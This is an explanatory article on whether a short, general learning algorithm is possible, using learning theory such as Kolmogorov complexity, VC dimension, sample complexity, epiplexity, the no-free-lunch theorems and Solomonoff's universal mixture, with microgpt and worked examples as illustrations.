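# How to Judge Whether a Simple General Learning Algorithm Can Work

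## What does it mean to say that a simple algorithm can learn almost anything?

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data into predictions or actions. Most learning algorithms suit one kind of problem, such as fitting a line to measurements or sorting email. Since the early days of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers have also proposed a single short algorithm that could learn almost any task, given enough data and time. The British mathematician Alan Turing made an early proposal of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it (Proudfoot, 2017).

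Later proposals make very different claims. An engineer whose program has mastered fifty games and a mathematician with a proof about infinite sequences may both speak of a general learner, but evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to the other.

### Learners and learned models

The *learner* is the algorithm, and the *learned model* is what it has stored after training. *microgpt*, published by the AI researcher Karpathy in February 2026, is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of neural network behind chatbots. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. Karpathy's 200 lines are the learner, and the weights are the learned model. If someone trains the network on a list of names, then starts over with a list of recipes, the algorithm stays the same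 but the weights come out different. A short learner can produce an enormous learned model, so we can tell little about an algorithm's length from the size of the network it trained.

Learners work in three standard settings:

- In sequence prediction, the learner sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and must predict the next number.
- In learning from labelled examples, it sees photographs that people have marked "cat" or "dog" and must label a new one.
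- In learning from reward, it plays a video game, sees the screen and the score, and must find actions that raise the score.

The settings overlap. A label is the next item in a sequence of alternating photographs and labels. An agent that can predict the score each action leads to can pick the best action. Theorists therefore often study sequence prediction alone.

### Universal computers, computable sequences and inductive bias

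Computer science gives "almost anything" a boundary through the idea of a *universal computer*, a machine that can carry out any computation that any other digital computer can, given the right program and enough storage. Turing added the qualification "considerations of speed apart". He described a human clerk who follows a book of rules and has unlimited paper. The clerk can do a different job when given a different book, just as a universal computer can when given a different program. But a person has to write each of those programs, whereas a general learner would have to find the program from data.

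A *computable sequence* is an endless string of symbols that some program on a universal computer can write out one after another. The string 010101... and the digits of pi are both computable. Legg considers only computable sequences in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, because by definition algorithms cannot predict the others, such as the halting sequence, which records for every program whether it ever stops. On the strictest reading, then, an algorithm that can learn "anything" would be a *universal predictor*, which would eventually predict every computable sequence correctly.

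Data alone never determine what comes next. The sequence 2, 4 fits both "add two" and "double", so the next number could be 6 or 8. A learner that answers 6 has a built-in preference for the first rule. This is an *inductive bias*, an assumption that makes a learner favour some explanations of the data over others that fit equally well. Even a learner with no knowledge of its task has one. A preference for short explanations is also an inductive bias, and many proposals for general learners rely on it.

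### A short learner that is not general

A short learning algorithm is not necessarily general. In the forum essay *One possible approach to develop the best possible general learning algorithm*, Llopart argues that a simpler algorithm holds less information, which ensures that it is not specific to any task. A very small learner shows the error in this argument.

Consider a predictor that always predicts the last symbol again. Its code fits on one line, and its learned model is one stored symbol.

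| Sequence | Predictions, from the second symbol on | Actual symbols | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000... | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | none |
| 01010... | 0 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 0 | every time |

More data never helps on the alternating sequence. The code contains no facts about any task, but its one rule builds in the assumption that things stay as they are. Even a single line of code that can hold few task-specific facts can impose a narrow inductive bias.

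A program with the reverse rule, which predicts the opposite of the last symbol, is about as short. It learns 0101... but fails completely on 0000.... A programmer could keep both rules and have the program follow whichever has made fewer errors so far, using the repetition rule when they tie. This learner is a few lines longer and can learn both sequences, but on 00110011... it gets every second symbol wrong, forever. The programmer can add a rule for that sequence too, but each added rule makes the program longer. The impossibility theorems address how far a programmer can widen the program's scope without adding code.

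A single impressive success can also mislead. Legg considers a predictor that always predicts 0. It learns every sequence that ends in unbroken zeros, because its predictions are all correct once those zeros begin. Such a sequence can open with a million random digits, which give it a very high Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it). The predictor then counts as having learned a sequence far more complex than itself, even though it learned nothing about the random digits.

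### Four parts of the claim

The claim that a simple algorithm can learn almost anything therefore consists of at least four assertions, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

The learner has to be short. Ten thousand specialised programs with a switch to choose among them might cover many tasks, but they would not be short. The learner also has to be broad in scope, which the one-line predictor is not. People must be able to get the data it needs. A learner that requires a million labelled scans is useless for a disease with three hundred known patients, however short and general its code. Finally, it has to run in a reasonable time. Universal search tries all programs, with more time for shorter ones, until one solves the problem. It is short and extremely general, but on most interesting problems it would take longer than anyone could wait. A learner is *workable*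 only if people can obtain the data, memory and computing time it needs across the whole range of tasks claimed for it.

Reports of simple learners often cover only some of these parts. Karpathy writes that beyond his 200 lines, "everything else is just efficiency". This is a fair description of the algorithm, and *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) confirms that the file uses no outside libraries. But efficiency determines whether a learner can run in a practical amount of time, and plain Python would be far too slow for training a commercial chatbot. Llopart proposes recording the hardware, computing time and code length for each candidate, then testing it on unseen games. That covers length, time and scope, but not data, which here means the number of games the learner had to play.

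### Three strengths of the claim

The most modest claim is that some short algorithm with these powers exists, whether or not anyone knows what it is. General arguments, such as arguments from biology, can support this *existence claim*.

A *limit claim* concerns a particular learner with unlimited resources. Legg gives an exact version. A predictor *p* can learn to predict a sequence *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃... if there is some number *m* such that

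*p*(*x*₁...*x*ₙ) = *x*ₙ₊₁ for every *n* ≥ *m*.

This means that the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited computing time, storage and data. The number *m* can be any size, and nobody needs to know it. A predictor that gets the first 10¹⁰⁰ symbols wrong and every later one right has learned the sequence by this definition.

A *working claim* is that a particular program learns specific real tasks within a given budget. Only experiments can establish such a claim. Neither a working claim nor a limit claim implies the other. The 10¹⁰⁰ errors show that a limit claim can hold without a working claim, and a program that does well on a thousand practical tasks may still be unable to learn some quite simple sequence, however long it runs.

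The claim that every task has some learner that can learn it is much weaker than the claim that a single learner can learn every task. Legg proves the weaker claim for computable sequences by building a separate predictor for each sequence. The predictor contains the program that generates the sequence. It counts the symbols seen so far, runs that program one symbol further and outputs the result. This predictor is never wrong and is barely longer than the generating program, but it has learned nothing, because whoever built it put the answer in. A list of tasks, each with its own successful program, also supports only the weaker claim.

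### Franz's general compressor

In *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, Franz (2015) proposed that AI research should aim at one general algorithm for compressing data. Compression matters because it is closely related to prediction. In *A theory of incremental compression*, Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi (2019) give the example of a short program that prints a million zeros in a loop. The program could just as well continue, so it predicts what follows. Franz also relied on Marcus Hutter's theoretical work, in which an ideal predictor combined with a rule for seeking reward becomes a general agent.

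The scope that Franz claims is broad in one direction and limited in another. He observes that most AI programs solve complex problems of one kind, whereas people solve fairly simple problems of very many kinds. So he wants an algorithm that solves *all* problems below some threshold of complexity, after which researchers would raise the threshold. He also says how to measure progress. Run every program up to a certain length for a limited time and collect the outputs. Hand each output to the compressor, and compare the program it finds with the best one, where "best" takes account of both length and running time. The score is

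(length of data − length of program found) / (length of data − length of best program).

If the data take 100 bits, the best program 20 and the compressor's program 40, the compressor saves 60 bits where the best program saves 80, so its score is 60/80, or 0.75. An average score close to 1 over all the outputs would mean that the compressor is general up to that threshold. This makes "almost anything" possible to check for small programs, but the number of programs grows exponentially with their length, so the check soon becomes impractical.

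The compressor is meant to work in layers. Franz imagines a string of 1,024 binary digits that is all zeros except for ten blocks of ones. Listing the start and length of each block takes 20 numbers of 10 bits each, or 200 bits. If the blocks also start at regular intervals and share one length, two numbers are enough, and the description shrinks to 20 bits, not counting the program itself. The same algorithm would have found both regularities, first in the digits and then in its own description of them. Its inductive bias would change as it worked, because it would begin with a small set of simple hypotheses and widen the set only in directions that the data support.

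The hard part is finding suitable hypotheses in arbitrary data, and Franz says he does not know how the algorithm would do this. He is most confident that the algorithm is short, concluding from the size of the human genome, about 715 megabytes, that it "must be simple compared to modern software". He is less sure that the data will contain enough information. For example, he notes that the first digits of pi may not be enough for a learner to infer pi without knowing some trigonometry.

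The 2015 paper expresses a hope about running time but gives no estimate. Franz and colleagues later provided a partial one. Suppose a description consists of three independent 10-bit pieces. Searching for the whole description involves about 2³⁰ candidates, roughly a billion, while searching for one piece at a time involves about 3 × 2¹⁰, roughly three thousand. This comparison ignores how long each candidate program runs. Their ideal scheme also turned out not to be computable, so they proposed a computable search, ALICE, instead.

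### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, makes the claim about a different kind of algorithm, a simple one that would itself produce general AI, by which he roughly means AI as smart as humans or smarter. He contrasts this with the usual "manual" approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one by one and then combine them. The algorithm would search for network designs and learning rules, and generate the environments in which its agents train.

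Environment generation is the least developed of these, and Clune illustrates it with POET, which he built with colleagues. POET starts with a simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. When the robot does well enough, the system copies the course with small changes and keeps the new course if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots. The best robot then trains on the new course, while training continues on the old one. When training on a course has stalled, progress sometimes resumes because a robot trained on another course takes over. But the courses could vary only in their hills, gaps and obstacles. Clune acknowledges that such a simulator can never present a door or a game of chess, so the robots can learn only from the kinds of challenges it can generate.

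Clune's main evidence for the general claim is Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm that eventually produced the human mind. This actual case is strong evidence that a short algorithm can produce broad abilities, although Clune adds that evolution needed the right conditions, and nobody has written those down to see how long the description would be. Evolution doesn't show that such an algorithm can work with limited data or time, since it had a whole planet of environments and, in Clune's words, "unfathomable amounts of computation". He predicts that researchers will find shortcuts that make the process orders of magnitude more efficient, but leaves open whether they will be enough.

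In this proposal, a simple outer algorithm, slow and wasteful with data, produces an inner learner that, like a person, could pick up a new problem from a few examples. Clune answers the complaint that his approach needs too much data by arguing that what matters is how many examples the finished learner needs when, say, a new disease appears. That is reasonable if someone has the resources to run the outer search once. But the inner learner might be as intricate as a brain, so neither algorithm should be credited with both simplicity and the ability to learn from little data. Clune also concedes that even the outer algorithm needs some hand-chosen building blocks, such as the types of artificial neuron, though he expects it to need fewer than the manual approach does.

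| Part of the claim | Franz | Clune |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Asserts it | Asserts it of the outer algorithm |
| Broad scope | All problems below a complexity threshold | General AI |
| Obtainable data | Doubts that the data always suffice | The algorithm generates its own |
| Affordable time | Hopes for it | Leaves it open |
| Strength | Existence, with a research plan | Existence, with evolution as the example |

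Neither paper makes a working claim, since neither author had a finished algorithm to test. Clune's line of research has since attracted major investment. According to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, an investor's announcement, he co-founded the company of that name, which aims to build AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. The company launched in 2026 with $650 million in funding. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* noted that it had published no technical results at the time.

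## How is the complexity of a learner measured?

Franz and Clune both called their algorithms simple before either had any code to measure. Once code exists, its length is the obvious measure of simplicity, and theorists have defined it precisely. But a short program can still need an enormous amount of data or time, and other measures track those.

### Program length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of an object *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops, on a fixed universal computer *U*:

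K(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Here |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits. The million zeros in Franz's example have a low K. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K close to a million, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself.

A learner's K is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions from the same data, so comments and clumsy code add nothing to it. No algorithm can compute K for every object. Any working program gives an upper limit, but ruling out a shorter one is usually impossible. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that every formal system of proof has some length *L* beyond which it cannot prove that any particular string is more complex than *L*. On typical machines, *L*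 is at most a few thousand bits. So although a programmer can show that a learner is short by writing it down, nobody can show that a large learner has no short equivalent.

K also depends on the choice of universal computer, or equivalently of programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this matters. For any two universal computers *U*₁ and *U*₂ there is a constant *C* such that, for every *x*,

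|K₁(*x*) − K₂(*x*)| ≤ *C*.

This is because a programmer can write an interpreter for one machine's language in the other's. Any program for the first machine then runs on the second with the interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length does not depend on *x*. If *C* is 100,000 bits, it hardly affects the complexity of a billion-bit file.

For short learners, however, *C* can be larger than everything else. Suppose learner A takes 2,000 bits in one language and learner B takes 3,000. In a second language, which happens to have B's main operation built in, A takes 2,500 bits and B takes 500. Both rankings are consistent with the theorem. Someone could even design a language in which a one-bit program runs any learner they like. A claim that a learner is short therefore needs a language that nobody designed with this learner in mind, and a small difference in length between two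 learners means very little. (The size of the genome raises a similar problem, since it takes a cell to read one.)

### The smallest predictor for a sequence

K measures how hard a sequence is to describe, which can be very different from how hard it is to learn. Legg therefore defines a second measure, the length of the smallest predictor that can learn the sequence *ω*:

K̇(*ω*) = min { |*p*| : *p* can learn to predict *ω* }

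"Learn" has the meaning it had in Legg's limit claim: after some point the predictor makes no more mistakes.

A sequence that repeats a random string of a million binary digits forever has a Kolmogorov complexity K of about a million bits, since any program that prints the sequence has to contain the string. This is a harder case than a million random digits followed by zeros, where the complexity is all at the start. Someone who starts reading the repeating sequence after a billion digits still needs about a million bits to describe the rest.

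Yet a tiny predictor can learn it. After each digit, the predictor finds the shortest block that, repeated from the start, produces all the digits so far. It then predicts the next digit of that repetition. It makes many mistakes during the first million digits, but by the end of the second copy at the latest, it has found a block that works and is never wrong again. The same few lines of code work for a block of any size, so K̇ is close to zero for all these sequences. The predictor doesn't need to contain the million digits because it can read them from the data.

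K̇ is never much larger than K, since the program that generates a sequence can also serve as its predictor. Legg uses K̇ to prove limits on general learners. Like the limit claim, K̇ ignores how much data learning takes, which in this example is up to two million digits.

### The richness of the hypothesis class

Theorists look at the set of rules a learner can choose from, called its *hypothesis class*, to find out how much data it needs. A learner with only two possible rules needs few examples to choose between them, but one whose rules can fit any data can't infer anything from finding a rule that fits.

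The usual measure for yes/no labels is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "everyone above height *h* is tall" have VC dimension 1. They can give one person either label, depending on whether *h* is below or above that person's height, but no *h* makes the shorter of two people tall and the taller one not. Straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side have VC dimension 3. They can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways, but no set of four points can be labeled in every way.

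A class of yes/no classifiers can be learned from a fixed number of examples, whatever their source, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

VC dimension can be very different from program length. The rule "answer yes if sin(*ax*) is positive" fits on one line and has a single adjustable number, *a*. Its VC dimension is infinite because, for any number of suitably chosen points, some value of *a* produces each possible labelling. The class of all programs also has infinite VC dimension, so a general learner cannot treat all programs alike and needs an inductive bias, such as a preference for short ones.

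VC dimension describes the whole class of rules a learner can represent and does not depend on which rule it tends to pick. A network with a billion weights can represent extremely complicated functions, but training may lead it to a fairly simple one. The number of weights is also a poor measure of complexity. *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (Wan, 2025) gives the example of a network with 10,000 weights that all equal 1, which is far simpler than a network of the same size with random weights.

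### Few examples, hopeless computing

*Sample complexity* is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy. To calculate it for a finite class of rules *H*, suppose that at least one rule in *H* labels everything correctly, and that the learner picks any rule that fits all *m* of its examples. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction *ε* of cases.

1. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − *ε*.
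2. It gets all *m* right with probability at most (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is at most e^(−*εm*).
3. With |*H*| rules in the class, the probability that any bad rule fits all the examples is at most |*H*| e^(−*εm*).
4. To keep this probability below *δ*, it is enough that *m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*.

Let *H* be all programs of up to 100 bits. There are 2¹⁰¹ − 1 bit strings of up to that length, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, so ln|*H*| is about 70. For an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence, *ε* and *δ* are both 0.01, and ln(1/*δ*) is about 4.6. The result is (70 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 7,500 examples, which one person could label in a few days.

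Finding the program by testing every candidate would take about 80 trillion years on a computer that tested a billion programs per second. That is nearly 6,000 times the age of the universe. For longer programs, the search time outgrows the data needed by even more, because the amount of data grows with program length while the number of candidates grows exponentially.

| Longest program | Examples needed | Programs to try |
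|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | about 7,500 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| 200 bits | about 14,400 | 3.2 × 10⁶⁰ |

The calculation assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the later test cases. It also assumes that a perfect program exists. Without that last assumption the data needs go up, but not out of reach. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) use a standard bound for this case. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true error exceeds the error on *n* examples by no more than

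√( (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n* ),

where *L* is the length in bits of a code for the chosen rule. With *L* = 100, keeping the gap to 1% takes about 370,000 examples. Because *L* belongs to the rule the learner picks, and not to the whole class, a learner that settles on a short program gets a better guarantee from the same data.

Trying every program is the crudest method, and for some classes there are much better ones. There are infinitely many straight lines, but a computer can quickly find one that separates two groups of points. For other classes there is probably no shortcut. A cryptographic *pseudorandom generator* is a short, fast program that expands a secret key into a long string of digits. A few hundred digits may be enough in principle to determine a 100-bit key. But if the generator is secure, no learner without the key can predict the next digit noticeably better than by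 guessing, unless its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the key's length. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, although much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do, some tasks have short solutions and need only modest amounts of data, but no practical learner can solve them.

### Running time

Running time is the number of steps a learner takes, including both training and use. Training a neural network with *N* weights on *D* tokens (pieces of text, such as words or characters) takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and running the trained network on *D* tokens takes about 2*ND*. Training a network with 100 million weights on two billion tokens would therefore take about 10¹⁸ operations.

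Training time depends heavily on the implementation. Karpathy's microgpt takes about a minute to train on a laptop. A commenter on Karpathy's code page rewrote it with NumPy, a library for fast arithmetic, and reported that each training step ran about 250 times faster. The minute is therefore mostly due to the slowness of plain Python, and operation counts are better for comparing algorithms.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined length and time into one number. Levin's measure adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time *t* in steps:

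Kt(*x*) = min { |*p*| + log₂ *t* : *U*(*p*) outputs *x* in *t* steps }

Under this measure, doubling a program's speed offsets one extra bit of length. A 100-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps scores 140. A 120-bit program that prints the same string in 2¹⁰ steps scores 130, which is better even though the program is longer.

Levin's score uses the logarithm of a program's running time, *t*, because of how long it takes to search for the program. A universal search that gives each program a share of time proportional to 2^(−|*p*|) takes about 2^|*p*| × *t* steps to finish program *p*, which is 2 to the power of the program's score. Each extra point therefore doubles the search time, so even a modest score can mean an impossibly long search. For example, a million pseudorandom digits might score only a few thousand, because a short and fast program prints them, but 2 to the power of a few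 thousand is far more steps than any computer could ever take.

### Total code length

Another measure, *code length*, is calculated from a learner's predictions. The learner sees the data one item at a time and gives a probability to each possible next item. If it gave probability *q* to the item that then appears, that item adds log₂(1/*q*) bits to the dataset's code length. An item given probability 1/2 adds one bit, and an item given a probability close to 1 adds almost nothing.

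The name is literal, because a sender could transmit the data in that many bits. In the procedure Wan describes, the sender and the receiver start with the same training program and random seed, so their networks are identical. The sender encodes the first token using the network's probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train their networks on it. The networks are still identical, so they can repeat these steps for every later token. The sender never transmits the weights, however many there are, because the receiver rebuilds them. The full message is the encoded data, the number of tokens and the program.

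This measures the length of the learner and its speed of learning on the same scale. If a learner needs many examples, its early predictions are poor, and that counts against it. A learner with task knowledge written into its code predicts well from the start, but its extra code counts against it too.

Program length can also limit how far a learner's code length exceeds a predictor's. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers a learner that averages the predictions of many predictors, giving each a starting weight *w* and then shifting weight to those that do well. On any data, the learner's code length exceeds that of any one predictor by at most log₂(1/*w*). For a predictor with a starting weight of 1/1,024, the difference is at most 10 bits over the entire sequence. If each predictor is a program with a starting weight of 2^(−length), the difference is at most the program's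 length.

Code length does not measure computing time, and noise in the data can hide differences between learners. Qiu and colleagues split the expected total code length into a part due to randomness in the data, which even a perfect predictor can't avoid, and a part due to the learner's errors. In photographs, where the exact value of each pixel is largely unpredictable, the first part can be so large that good and bad learners have similar totals.

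### Measures for learners with limited computing

Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure that separates structure from noise and includes a time limit. Consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit *T*. Choose the program *P* that minimises

|*P*| + expected value of log₂(1/*P*(*X*)).

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the length of the data when encoded using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is called the *epiplexity* of the data and the second its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with this much computing could extract, and time-bounded entropy is the amount of information that still looks random to that learner.

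Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because the very short program "each digit is a coin flip" predicts them as well as any longer program. The sequence 0101... also has almost none, because a short program predicts it perfectly. The output of a pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity, but under a realistic time limit it gets nearly the same values as coin flips, which matches what a real learner would find.

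The paper tests the measure on language models trained to predict cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The models saw a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The results varied greatly from rule to rule, even though all the rules are about equally short.

| Rule | What the model learned | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
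|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A simple pattern, quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Nothing | High | Low |
| 54 | More and more structure with more computing | Medium | High |

Another model tested on rule 54 could work through the intermediate steps one by one. With little compute, it did worse than the direct model. Above a certain amount of compute, it suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity fell sharply, probably because the model had learned the short rule itself. In this case, a learner with little compute needed a larger learned model than one with plenty, because it had to learn many approximate regularities in place of a calculation it couldn't carry out.

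Computation also explains where the information in a large learned model comes from when the learner is short. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. Its weights contain very little information as measured by K, because the algorithm and the rules of chess are both short and anyone could regenerate the weights by running the algorithm again. But the weights contain megabytes of information that no one could get without doing that computation.

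Epiplexity mainly describes data, and it is hard to measure. Nobody can search all programs, so researchers search only among neural networks, and the result depends on how well they train them. Their quick estimate, which they describe as a heuristic, is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss (the loss is the average error of its predictions). With a more careful method, they found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games, and the least in small images, where over 99% of the information was random. So far they have proved only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's size, which is much slower than it seems to grow in natural data.

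*Requential coding*, a careful method from Qiu and colleagues, measures how much information training has put into a network. A teacher network trains on real data. A student network generates random samples, and the teacher selects which ones the student trains on. A receiver can rebuild the student from only its starting state, the training code, the random seed and a list of the samples the teacher selected. When the two networks nearly agree, each selection takes very few bits to record.

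For language models with a standard balance of size and training data, the total came to about one bit per weight, whereas ordinary storage uses 16 or 32. At equal accuracy, larger networks had shorter codes than smaller ones. The authors attribute part of this advantage to the extra computing that larger networks use. The code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher.

Other researchers have started to adapt epiplexity. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes counting the bits of structure an agent learns per joule of energy. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that current estimates require too much computation to guide a network during training.

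### Where complexity hides

All these measures depend on what someone decides to count as part of the learner. A developer can make a program look simpler by moving complexity to a place nobody counts. Microgpt is a good program to audit because all of its code is public and little of its complexity is hidden.

| Part of microgpt | Amount | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 200 lines | 10 kilobytes |
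| Weights | 4,192 numbers | 34 kilobytes |
| File of names | 32,033 names | 230 kilobytes |
| Names used in the standard run | 1,000 names | 7 kilobytes |

The standard run takes 1,000 training steps with one name per step, so it reads only 3% of the file, and the code is longer than the text it learns from. Encoding the names by guessing at random among 27 symbols (26 letters and a marker for the end of a name) takes 4.75 bits per symbol. After training, it takes about 3.4 bits. Over 1,000 names, this saves little more than 1 kilobyte, far less than the 10 kilobytes of code. Over the whole file, the same rate would save about 38 kilobytes, which is more than the size of the code.

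**Libraries.** Even without outside libraries, microgpt relies on Python for logarithms, random numbers and memory management. This reliance is a practical example of the constant in the invariance theorem. Leaving Python out of the count is reasonable because it existed long before microgpt and serves many other purposes. Leaving out a library made for training neural networks, such as PyTorch, would be harder to justify. Karpathy's nanochat, a small but complete ChatGPT-style system, has about 8,000 lines and also uses PyTorch. Willison (2025) reports that four hours of training on a rented machine with eight graphics processors, costing about $100, produces a nanochat model that can hold a conversation. Much of nanochat's extra code is for speed and the chat interface, but the program is still 40 times as long as microgpt, which produces plausible names with 200 lines.

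**Tuned settings.** Karpathy set about a dozen numbers in microgpt by hand, including the size of the network and the rate at which the weights change. One setting clearly depends on the data. The network can use at most 16 characters, and the longest name has 15, according to a comment in the code. With recipes instead of names, the program would train on only the first 16 characters of each recipe. Settings take up very little code, but finding them can take a lot of computing. Choosing the best of 1,000 trial runs adds at most 10 bits of information, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10, yet it multiplies the computing by 1,000. A fair account includes the trial runs. Karpathy writes that for the largest models, teams run many smaller experiments to find good settings before they risk the full training run.

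Microgpt uses no simulator, but AlphaZero trained in one that supplied unlimited games under exactly the right rules. A chess simulator adds little code because the rules are short. A simulator for a walking robot has to include gravity, friction and collisions, and may be far longer than the learner that trains in it. If the learner would later have to work without the simulator, its data needs should be measured in the real world.

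**Curated data.** Someone collected the names, put them in lower case and wrote one on each line. Commercial developers do much more. They remove duplicates, filter trillions of tokens for quality and decide how much text to include from each field. Later they add conversations that people have selected or written, and train the model on scores for its answers. This work puts human judgement about the task into the data, so no measure of the learner's code includes it. Training the same learner on unfiltered data would show how much the judgement contributes.

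**Pretrained weights.** Microgpt starts from random weights, so it has no pretrained weights to count. Many systems that seem to learn a new task from ten examples start from a network already trained on much of the internet. At about one bit per weight, a network with a billion weights contains roughly 125 megabytes of learned information, more than 10,000 times the size of microgpt's code. Anyone who loads such a network has to count either the weights as part of the learner, which is then no longer short, or the earlier training as part of the learner's data and computation, which then include far more than ten examples.

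## Do impossibility theorems rule out a simple general learner?

A learner can be as short as microgpt, but several theorems limit how much a learner can learn. The theorems make different assumptions, and some count failures on tasks nobody would ever meet, yet people often cite them as proof that a simple general learner cannot exist.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and other researchers proved the *no-free-lunch theorems*: averaged over all possible problems of a given kind, no learner does better than any other. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state a version for labelled examples. A problem consists of a finite set of items with one label each. The learner sees some of the labels and guesses the rest. If every assignment of labels is equally likely, any learner's expected share of wrong guesses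 is

(|*Y*| − 1) / |*Y*|,

where |*Y*| is the number of possible labels. With two labels this is 1/2, which is no better than random guessing.

For example, eight items with the labels 0 and 1 allow 2⁸ = 256 problems. Suppose the learner has seen six of the labels, and all of them are 1. Four problems still fit:

| Label of item 7 | Label of item 8 | Errors from guessing 1, 1 | Errors from guessing 0, 0 |
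|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Either way the average is one error in two guesses, and a mixed guess does no better. The general proof uses the same argument. Whatever labels the learner has seen, each unseen item has the label 1 in exactly half of the problems consistent with them, so the seen labels carry no information about the unseen ones.

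This result applies equally to a learner with a million lines of code, so it isn't an argument against simple learners in particular. It also depends entirely on weighting all problems equally. In nearly all of these problems, the labels have no more pattern than coin flips, because few strings can be produced by a program much shorter than themselves. Lattimore and Hutter point out that equal weighting is a strange assumption about the world. Even if the sky has been blue for 1,000 years, it makes a green sky as likely as a blue one tomorrow.

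Lattimore and Hutter propose giving more weight to problems with short descriptions, and they prove that some learner then beats random guessing. Suppose all but a few labels are visible, and every visible label is 1. The rule "every item is 1" has a very short program, so it keeps a fixed share of the total weight however many items there are. A rule with an exception among the last few items has to specify which item it is, so its weight shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. A learner that guesses 1 for the hidden labels therefore gains a small advantage. They call this result "extremely weak". Unequal weights don't guarantee even this advantage, because all learners still tie under some symmetrical weightings.

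Their second result is more useful. They define a classifier that picks the simplest labelling that fits all the labels it has seen. If the training items are a small random sample from a large set, its share of errors is at most about

2 × (complexity of the true labelling) / (number of training examples).

If the true labelling takes 500 bits to describe and the learner trains on 100,000 of a million items, the limit is about 1%, ignoring some constants of a few hundred bits. The sample has to be random. For example, if the sixteen binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 are each labelled with their first digit, a learner that sees only the first eight sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight.

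This classifier relies on a single bias, a preference for simplicity, to get around the no-free-lunch theorems without separate knowledge about each field. But no program can implement it, because no program can compute the complexity of every labelling. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that ordinary compression programs might approximate it.

### Solomonoff's universal mixture

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor for sequences with a similar preference for simplicity. It averages over a pool of predictors, each of which gives a probability μᵢ(*x*) to every string *x*. Each predictor also has a positive starting weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture gives the string *x* the probability

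ξ(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ μᵢ(*x*),

and the probability that the next symbol is *b* is ξ(*xb*) / ξ(*x*).

For example, suppose a pool has three predictors: "every digit is a coin flip" with weight 1/2, "always 0" with weight 1/4, and "0 and 1 alternate, starting with 0" with weight 1/4. The data are 0101....

| Digits so far | Weight of "coin flip" | Weight of "always 0" | Weight of "alternate" | Probability given to the correct next digit |
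|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 010 | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 0101 | 1/9 | 0 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

The mixture's *regret* relative to one of its predictors is the extra code length it needs for the same data. This is at most −log₂ *w*ᵢ, as in the averaging learner described earlier, and the proof takes one line. The sum ξ(*x*) includes the term *w*ᵢ μᵢ(*x*), so it is at least as large as that term, and taking logarithms gives

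−log₂ ξ(*x*) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(*x*) − log₂ *w*ᵢ.

In the example, the alternating rule predicts the data perfectly and has a weight of 1/4, so the mixture's total log loss is at most 2 bits, even on an endless sequence. This bound holds wherever the data come from, but it only limits how much worse the mixture can do than the predictors in its pool. If they are all bad, the mixture may be bad too.

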